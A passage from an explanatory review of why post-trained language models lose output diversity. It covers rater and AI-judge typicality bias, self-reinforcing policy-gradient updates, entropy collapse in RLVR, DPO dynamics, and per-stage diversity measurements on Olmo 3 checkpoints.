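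Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each dataset. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the researchers counted how often the base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. The rates ranged from about 52% to 62%, compared with 50% by chance. They were lowest on OpenAI's TL;DR, a set of summaries rated by people. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest rate, 51.6%, is not clearly above chance.

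These rates are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer estimate because they don't control for quality. A preference for better answers would produce the same pattern if better answers were usually more predictable. Also, GPT-4 rather than human raters labeled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback.

### Per-token and whole-answer likelihood

The estimate of α and the theorem use different measures of typicality. The estimate comes from an answer's average log-probability per token, while the theorem uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If raters respond to the average, an answer with d tokens has a bias term of (α/d) ln q(y) in its reward. For answers of equal length, the exponent is then:

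γ = 1 + α/(βd)

This is the same as the original formula for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token answer, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is only about 1.03. The 87% in the table is therefore not a valid prediction for stories or essays.

The whole-answer version would also imply an implausible preference for short text. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer −200. At α = 0.57, the shorter answer would have a reward advantage of 57, so raters would almost never choose the longer one, though reward models are better known for favouring long answers.

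A bias towards high per-token likelihood can still narrow a model's output. Suppose the reference model writes two equally useful kinds of story equally often, and every story of the first kind is one standard deviation more typical per token than every story of the second. If raters prefer the first kind 59% of the time, as the HelpSteer estimate implies, the optimal model at β = 0.1 writes it about 97% of the time. But the kind raters favour is not always the one the reference model writes most often, because a rare plot can be told in very predictable sentences. A per-token bias therefore predicts blander wording more clearly than fewer ideas.

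Length may distort the estimate of α as well. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short texts can look atypical because they are short. The first few tokens are hard to predict without the topic as context, and a short text has few later tokens to lower the average surprise per token. One model's completion, "Silence", averaged 6.2 nats per token when they scored it alone. They corrected for this by placing the writing prompt before the story.

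Zhang and colleagues also score each answer conditional on its prompt, which should remove much of the problem. But later tokens may still be easier to predict than earlier ones, because the answer itself provides context. Long answers would then look more typical on average, and raters who simply liked fuller answers would produce a positive α. The regression on pairs of equal correctness can't rule this out because typicality is its only predictor.

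### Typicality and quality

Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or more complete. Raters would reasonably call that answer more helpful, and its text may also be easier to predict. In that case, a positive α would partly reflect the raters' good judgement. The theorem requires a preference for typical text that remains when true usefulness is equal, and a correctness rating measures only part of usefulness.

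Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate predictability from quality and found it difficult. They wanted pairs of stories that were similar in length and quality but differed in predictability, all written by the final version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Telling the model to write something improbable did not make its stories less predictable, as measured by OLMo-2's base model. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made them less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but the difference was smaller.

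They then scored four pairs from each of the two methods that had worked, without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one low-scoring story, a map shows a river that the next line says has not existed for centuries. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and median coherence was about the same for both groups, but a rater would sometimes have had good reason to choose the more predictable story.

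The reward equation also assumes that an answer's appeal keeps rising with its log-probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range, and repetition was a problem at the high end. Raters who prefer the more typical of two ordinary answers would presumably still reject a text that repeats one phrase. An α fitted to ordinary answers may therefore not apply to the extremely predictable text that the largest exponents make more likely.

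### Reward models and AI judges

The derivation works the same way wherever α comes from. A reward model could favour typical text even if raters did not, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions about the "best", "greatest" and "worst" thing ever. Common English words tended to score higher. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst".

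Positive words are more common in English, which might explain part of the relationship between word frequency and score. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the relationship remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They compared it to the mere-exposure effect and suspected that word frequencies had carried over from the base models into the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives related evidence about values. When asked for the greatest thing ever, a Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma models towards "Love".

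If some of the bias is inherited in this way, telling raters to ignore familiarity would remove only the part that comes from the raters themselves. DPO could not inherit bias in the same way, because it has no separate reward model.

Language models also act as raters, and some seem to favour predictable text more than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges with human voters on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They could compute perplexity for six of their original judges, and four of these favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more strongly than the human voters did. These four behaved similarly whether or not they had written one of the answers. Several Llama models tested later were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. Preference data labelled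 by AI could therefore contain a stronger typicality bias than data labelled by people.

More recent studies suggest that predictability explains only part of what AI judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. Judges also favoured English answers over Chinese ones even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

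Other researchers asked whether familiarity explains why judges favour their own answers or those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in answers from their own model family as to tokens in other answers. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though the authors warn that familiarity may also capture real quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted on a coding benchmark even among the most predictable answers. An experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues to authorship and had judges rate selections made by themselves and by other models. Their own selections should have seemed more familiar, but the judges showed no significant self-preference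 after controls for selection quality and how strictly each judge scored.

The last two results count against familiarity as the main cause of self-preference. They don't rule out a general preference for typical text, because a judge could favour predictable answers from every model and still have a separate preference for its own answers.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes a model prefer more predictable text. They had the model from each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other family. For every post-trained model, the estimated increase in preference for the more predictable story was below one percentage point relative to its base model. For pairs that differed widely in predictability, the upper bound on the increase was about five points. Each pair combined stories from two training stages, so predictability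 was hard to separate from other effects of training. A model's judgments may also not reflect what its preference data rewarded.

### Narrowing before preference training

The theorem describes preference training, so it can't explain variety that disappears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Zhang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models on poetry and measured embedding diversity of 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 71% of the loss occurred before preference training began. DPO then roughly halved the remaining diversity. Typicality bias could explain that second drop, but so could the amplification of any other small majority.

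Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability by scoring each family's stories with the other family's base model. Compared with stories generated before SFT, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. If typicality bias had strongly shaped these models' preference training, DPO should have made the stories more predictable to an outside base model, but they became slightly less predictable. The DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT stories to each family's final model, relative to its own base model, so DPO may have strengthened each family's own style more than it increased typicality in general.

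Typicality bias could also affect SFT through the choice of examples. If the labellers who helped to select text-davinci-002's training examples preferred typical text, those examples would have been more typical than the full set of model outputs they were chosen from, and the model would have learned to produce more typical text through ordinary next-token training. The exponent γ does not describe this process, because the training objective has no reward or KL penalty.

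## Training updates that narrow the model along the way

In GX-Chen and colleagues' task of choosing 1 or 2, training runs settled on different numbers even though they all had the same exact optimum. Training is meant to reach that optimum through many small updates, each based on a limited sample of the model's own answers, and those updates can leave the model narrower than the objective requires.

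### How a sampled answer reinforces itself

GRPO and PPO are common policy-gradient algorithms for reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An answer the model never samples is not reinforced, however good it is.

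*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful answers concentrates the model's distribution, so the model produces fewer new successful answers, and later updates reinforce an even narrower set.

Chance can start the narrowing. Suppose a model suggests Paris and Rome 50% of the time each, both earn a reward of 1, and no baseline is subtracted. A batch of four answers splits evenly only 37.5% of the time. If it contains Paris three times and Rome once, an update with a step size of 1 raises Paris's logit by 0.25 and lowers Rome's by the same amount. Paris's probability rises to 62%, so the next batch will probably also contain more Paris than Rome.

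In this simple case, though, the more common answer's lead doesn't tend to grow. When Paris is at 62%, each Rome sample shifts the odds further than each Paris sample does, but Rome comes up less often, so the two effects cancel on average. The split drifts at random, as gene frequencies do in a small population. It tends to stay near the extremes, because the rarer answer seldom comes up there and another sample of the common one changes very little.

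GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a group in which every answer is correct produces no update. But if Paris and Rome are both correct, and a group contains Paris three times, Rome once and four wrong answers, the update reinforces Paris three times and Rome once.

### Why common answers gain faster

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, removes chance from the argument. It considers a model with one adjustable logit per answer, unlimited samples and very small steps. If aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, then:

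d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The probabilities appear on the right because the model samples common answers more often and so reinforces them more often. When two answers share the same positive advantage a, the right side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ), so the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a model starts with Paris at 40%, Rome at 20% and an invalid answer at 40%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Solving the equations gives this path:

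| Invalid | Paris | Rome | Paris-to-Rome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8.1 |

When β is small, the KL-penalised optimum would filter out the invalid answers and leave Paris at 67% and Rome at 33%. The two cities earn the same reward throughout, so the updates cause the extra narrowing.

Sinha and colleagues say that this collapse is inevitable even with KL regularisation, but their proof contains no KL term. A KL penalty in effect subtracts β ln(p/q) from each answer's reward, where p is the answer's current probability and q is its probability under the reference model. This lowers the reward for any answer that has become more likely than it was in the reference model. In this simple setting, training then settles only at the exact optimum, but the correction can be very weak. At β = 0.01, if the Paris-to-Rome ratio has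 grown to four times its original value, the penalty gives Rome a reward advantage of only 0.014.

The effect also depends on the update rule. According to the paper's abstract, the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, which would leave tied answers at their original ratio. That rule applies to natural policy gradient, a different method that adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the output distribution. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out the logit changes for both methods in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, and note that developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it takes too much computation.

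### Inverse-probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Their version of GRPO, IPS-GRPO, estimates that probability from the outcome's frequency in the group. Suppose a group of eight answers contains Paris six times and Rome twice, and each answer earns a reward of 1. Each Paris reward becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each Rome reward becomes 1/0.25, or 4. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which is 2, so the update makes Paris less likely and Rome more likely. In the idealised setting, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

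They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid solutions are all listed. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small post-trained model, with a reward of 1 for any valid solution and a KL penalty. They measured the share of valid solutions that the model found through repeated sampling. FlowRL, the third method in the table, is also designed to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximising the average reward.

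| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the comparison leaves out Gemma before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. Recovery on the causal task didn't rise steadily with group size, even though larger groups should give better frequency estimates. At the best setting, recovery was 43.9% with groups of 16 but 25.6% with groups of 32.

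Sinha and colleagues also added the method to REINVENT, the molecule-design system that GX-Chen and colleagues used. The number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one. In their own REINVENT runs, GX-Chen and colleagues found more than 5,000 molecules on a similar hard task with twice as many evaluations, so the baseline seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

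Inverse-probability scaling requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. If the rule is an exact text match, each story in a group of eight differently worded stories has a frequency of one eighth. The scaling then multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's normalisation cancels this factor.

The scaling also changes the target. In the earlier travel example, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.9, the new target would be 34.5% Paris, 34.5% Rome and 31% Oslo. According to the paper, the correction shifts the objective's stationary solution. The correction's success therefore can't show that the original objective was sound and that the only problem was how training approached it.

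### The update-equation argument

Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had earlier attributed mode collapse to the baseline, a running estimate of the expected reward. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5, and the baseline equals the last reward. "Wedding" has a positive advantage when sampled after "party", and "party" has a negative one when sampled after "wedding". Each switch widens the gap between their logits by 0.5, so the gap grows without limit even though the rewards differ by only 0.5.

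The proposed alternative is action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), which compares each reward with the reward predicted for that word. Once the predictions reach 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", the advantages are zero and the updates stop. Each logit has then risen by exactly its word's reward, which gives "wedding" a probability of 62%. This is also the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1, so ACTDE also changes the distribution that training converges to.

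A commenter replied that the oscillation comes from estimating the baseline with a fixed learning rate, and that the true advantage doesn't oscillate. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a fixed learning rate. But even with a perfect baseline, maximising reward without a penalty would drive the probability of the higher-reward word towards 100% and that of "party" towards zero, so the example illustrates a problem with the objective more than with the baseline.

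Einhorn tested ACTDE on a three-layer transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. With ACTDE the model kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between trials, and the model may have been drifting towards choosing at random. Einhorn also tried to compare the two methods on pretrained language models, but the models couldn't learn the chosen text adventure game. Turner later added that empirical evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed.

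### When a model cannot represent the target

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies rewards that are either 1 or 0. As the penalty weight β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. If a network can't represent that distribution (misspecification), a weak penalty favours whichever distribution it can represent that is correct most often. Repeating one correct answer is easy, since the network has to learn only one token at each step, but covering all the correct answers in the right proportions is much harder because the choices at every step have to fit together.

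His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. In the model being trained, the last token can depend on the middle token but not on the first. To be correct every time, this model must produce only sequences whose first token can be inferred from the middle one, which limits it to three of the nine correct sequences.

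The trained model produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases at β = 0.2, and 000 alone in 97% of cases at β = 0.1. The filtered model had an entropy of about 2.0 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven answers.

Misspecification explains why the model went from nine sequences to three, but not why it then went from three to one. A model that produced only 000, 111 and 222, in the reference model's proportions, would be just as correct and have a smaller KL penalty. The trained model produces almost nothing but 000, so training must have stopped short of the best this model could do.

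Dymetman reports the same problem even when the trained model could represent the filtered model exactly. When the penalty was weak, early updates pushed the model towards a single answer before it could approach the target. Starting instead from a solution trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse. The objective and the type of model were the same in both cases, so the reduction came from the different starting point.

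Dymetman describes the misspecification argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Its relevance to large language models depends on how flexible they are. He cites proofs that, for some automatic checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat language models as flexible enough that the target's shape matters most.

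### Entropy collapse in RLVR

Cui and colleagues measured how quickly variety disappears in practice. They trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no KL penalty, and tracked the average entropy of the next token. About 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed a simple curve:

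R = b − a exp(H)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of tokens the model chooses among, falls towards 1. The maximum accuracy is b − a, at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

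Their explanation resembles that of Sinha and colleagues. For a small update with step size η, the change in entropy is approximately:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov[ln p, p × A]

Here A is a token's advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy falls when training rewards a token that is already likely and rises when it rewards a rare one. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and a few tokens contributed a disproportionate share of it. In the first step for one model, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

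Restraining the updates on these tokens kept entropy higher. It also raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 50.3% with one method, Clip-Cov, and to 52.2% with another, KL-Cov. An ordinary KL penalty towards the reference model kept entropy stable but worsened performance.

Cui and colleagues accepted that their curve might not be universal, and later experiments suggest that a model can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways. The table gives the model's average results on five mathematics benchmarks. All rows except the first two use four updates per batch.

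| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

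Holding entropy near its starting level didn't reduce accuracy. The last two rows support the feedback explanation, since training only on successes produced the lowest entropy and training only on failures produced the highest. In *UloRL* (2025), entropy rose when training skipped the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high confidence.

Another cause is clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. With a 20% limit, a successful token at 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in one batch, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, the final entropy was 0.539 instead of 0.018. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit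 increases it.

But higher entropy is not reliably better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. With Clip-Cov, another 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on the same benchmark within 400 steps. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on instruction following.

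### Where DPO moves probability

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but its updates can move probability in unintended directions on the way. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is:

L = −ln σ(β{ln[p(w)/q(w)] − ln[p(l)/q(l)]})

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 10% and β = 0.1. If training lowers the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The 14.9 percentage points they lose go to other answers, which may be worse than either.

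Jin and colleagues' analysis of GRPO shows that when an update pushes down one token, the probability it loses tends to go to the tokens that were already most likely. The update raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, pushing down the last with a step size of 1 changes them to about 46%, 31%, 19% and 3%. The most likely token gains the most, and the third loses probability even though the update did not push it down.

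The same arithmetic applies in DPO after the chosen and rejected answers diverge, because the chosen answer no longer counteracts the downward push on the rejected one. In GRPO, the model samples its own answers, so most of the tokens that training pushes down had a high probability, and lowering them spreads probability out. DPO's rejected answers often come from other models, and the model being trained may already give them a low probability. Pushing them down further then makes its most likely tokens even more likely.

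### Separating the path from the objective

A fair test would keep the reward, the reference model and β fixed and change only how training proceeds. Larger batches should reduce chance drift. In the example with Paris and Rome at 50% each, the log-odds typically shift by about 0.5 after a batch of four and by 0.125 after a batch of 64. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should also reduce the accumulated drift, by about 30%.

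Neither change would remove the advantage of common answers, which appears in Sinha and colleagues' equation even though the equation assumes unlimited samples and tiny steps. Removing it requires either a different update rule, such as natural policy gradient, or enough training for the KL penalty's weak pull to take effect. Sampling at a higher temperature during training doesn't seem to be enough. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding that this delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

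Dymetman came closest to a fair test by changing the starting point, but his model had only 27 possible outputs. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch in a real language model, but more updates per batch also meant more updates in total. The narrower models may therefore just have been closer to an end point that all the models would have reached with more training.

How much the training path matters probably depends on the rewards. In RLVR with a KL penalty, the exact optimum doesn't narrow the choice among correct answers with equal rewards. If a model flexible enough to reach that optimum still narrows the choice, the training process is responsible. In RLHF with a small β, the optimum itself can put nearly all the probability on one answer even when raters are split, so better updates would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

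## The training stage at which variety is lost

The proposed causes act at different stages of post-training, so finding the stage at which a model loses variety helps show which causes matter. Reinforcement learning directly on a base model is an especially useful case because it skips both SFT and preference training.

| Explanation | Where most of the loss should occur | Reinforcement learning directly on a base model |
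|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on narrow examples | SFT, especially if few authors wrote the data | No loss |
| Weak KL penalty and reward gaps | DPO or RLHF | Loss where acceptable answers earn different rewards |
| Raters' typicality bias | DPO or RLHF based on raters' votes | No loss if an automatic check gives the reward |
| Self-reinforcing updates | Any reinforcement learning stage, growing with training | Substantial loss |

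Several causes can operate in the same model, so a loss at one stage doesn't rule out causes that act at another.

### Earlier findings

Karouzos and colleagues summarise earlier studies that attributed the loss of variety to different stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) found that variety in story writing dropped most steeply at DPO. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss of variety in reasoning to SFT.

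Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs separately after each step of a controlled training pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

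Other studies compared finished models, which makes it harder to identify the stage at which variety is lost. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analysed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different authors. It attributed this to overfitting during alignment, which includes both instruction tuning and RLHF.

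Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tested whether ten open models could imitate a population of different people. In one task, each simulated person chose twice which of 88 colours they most associated with a word, so the researchers could compare the variation between people with the variation within one person's answers. Human participants scored 15.82 on this measure of diversity, and every model scored well below that. Models trained on human or AI preferences were about as diverse as their counterparts without that training, or less so. The exception was the Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature.

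A second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and only a few models without preference training reached the human level. The models without preference training included both base models and instruction-tuned models, and only comparisons with the instruction-tuned ones isolate the effect of preference training.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One is the base model. Three come from the Think line, whose models write out their reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, whose models answer directly. Each line has one checkpoint after each of three training stages: SFT, DPO and RLVR. The remaining six are RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Four of them trained on mathematics,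 programming, instruction following or general chat, and the other two are longer runs on mathematics and programming.

The 15 tasks cover summarising, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, story writing and contested values. Most have 500 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, then applied the four measures described earlier. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the figures describe only the final answers.

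The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Sampling every model at the same temperature slightly understates the losses in diversity. The base model's embedding diversity averaged 0.323 at the shared temperature, but 0.368 at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0.

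The Instruct models lost more variety at SFT than at DPO, as did the much larger Tülu 3 models in Zhang and colleagues' poetry results.

### Why wording became more varied

Post-training made the Think line's stories more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Supervised fine-tuning could have caused this if the example stories told the same plot in different words, because training strengthens what the examples have in common.

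The low sampling temperature explains roughly a fifth of the rise. At the recommended settings, the base model's stories had an n-gram diversity of 0.36, up from 0.23 but far below the final Think model's 0.80.

Wording became more varied on some tasks but less varied on others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, n-gram diversity fell from 0.45 in the base model to 0.32 in the final Think model and 0.36 in the final Instruct model. There are fewer ways to word a short calculation than a story. Final answers on one set of news summaries also became less varied in wording and meaning.

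### How far the data explains the stage

The Think and Instruct lines use the same sequence of methods but lose the most variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's data coming from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. On this account, narrow data had removed most of Think's variety before DPO began, whereas Instruct still had some that DPO could remove.

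The Instruct line, however, didn't start from the base model. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), its SFT began from the Think model that had already completed SFT. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62%. The "38% loss" in the table is therefore what remained after a partial recovery from a 62% loss.

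This recovery is good evidence for Skobelev and colleagues' argument that supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. It also means the two lines aren't independent. The Instruct models may have kept some of Think's narrowing, and nobody has measured what the same Instruct data would do to the base model.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table shows six of the fifteen, again as percentages of the base model's embedding diversity.

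| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RLVR | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| User requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 |
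| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

In the first three rows, where many different answers would be acceptable, both lines lost most of their variety by the end of SFT. These open-ended requests are the closest to the definition of mode collapse. When Alpaca, a set of general instructions, is included, the average loss at that point is 60% for Think and 56% for Instruct. DPO then removed only another 9% from Instruct. The shift towards DPO comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and a task of predicting a program's output.

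Some of the variety that DPO removed from Instruct may have had little value. After SFT, a language model judge preferred the Instruct model's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model's. After DPO, which made the summaries more alike, the judge preferred them 95% of the time. For six other tasks, Karouzos and colleagues separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost among correct answers, and the proportions differ widely across tasks.

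A shortage of remaining variety doesn't fully explain why DPO had so little effect on Think. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think still had, compared with more than a third of Instruct's. The two lines also differed in their preference data, not just in their diversity before DPO. Instruct's data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

For most preference pairs in Olmo 3's DPO data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of asking human raters to choose. Human typicality bias therefore can't directly explain the variety Olmo 3 lost during DPO, though an AI judge might have a similar bias. The narrow-data explanation can also apply to DPO, because one model wrote most of the answers that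 training favoured.

The SFT data also weakens the case that having one answer per prompt causes the narrowing. For many programming problems, Ettinger and colleagues included up to 16 answers to the same prompt, all written by QwQ-32B. The Think model still lost about 72% of the base model's embedding diversity on two programming benchmarks at this stage. Sampling a narrow teacher several times still gives the student only that teacher's range of answers. More answers per prompt should help most when they come from different authors, although this comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

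### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning

The RL-Zero result counts against the claim that optimising a reward is enough to collapse a model. These models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity, even without the KL penalty that the Conjecture researchers credited with preserving variety.

None of the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning runs in the study had that penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from their algorithm because it restricts how far training can move the model. They used the same algorithm for all three lines, so the lack of a penalty can't explain why RL-Zero kept more variety than Think or Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without one let the Think model recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But Instruct also trained without one, and it lost another 5%.

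The result fits the objective better than it fits Sinha and colleagues' equations. Without a penalty, the objective gives the same score to every split of probability among equally rewarded answers, whereas the equations predict that common correct answers will become more probable relative to rare ones during training.

The 93% figure may be weak evidence against that prediction if the RL-Zero models changed little in training. The table compares five cases with the base model. For Alpaca and stories, the score is how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's, so 50% means no improvement.

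| RL-Zero run and task | Score before | Score after | Embedding diversity before | Embedding diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, on GSM8K | 56% | 61% | 0.172 | 0.154 |
| General chat, on stories | 50% | 54% | 0.540 | 0.523 |
| Instruction following, on IFEval | 45% | 60% | 0.349 | 0.397 |
| Longer programming run, on HumanEval | under 20% | about 66% | 0.411 | 0.439 |
| General chat, on Alpaca | 50% | 77% | 0.319 | 0.155 |

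The model barely improved in the first two rows, so it is unsurprising that its variety hardly changed. Much of the 93% average comes from cases like these. The next two rows are stronger evidence, because reinforcement learning improved performance considerably without lowering overall diversity. In the programming case, though, the correct solutions were more alike than the base model's.

By contrast, the general chat run in the last row halved the diversity of the model's answers to Alpaca instructions, while making them much better. Its reward came partly from a language model judge that scored answers between 0 and 1, so two acceptable answers could earn different rewards. Under the objective, such differences are expected to narrow the model's answers. But graded rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-following run, which gave rewards of only 0 or 1, reduced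 diversity on Alpaca almost as much, to 0.176, and the judge usually preferred the base model's answers to that run's.

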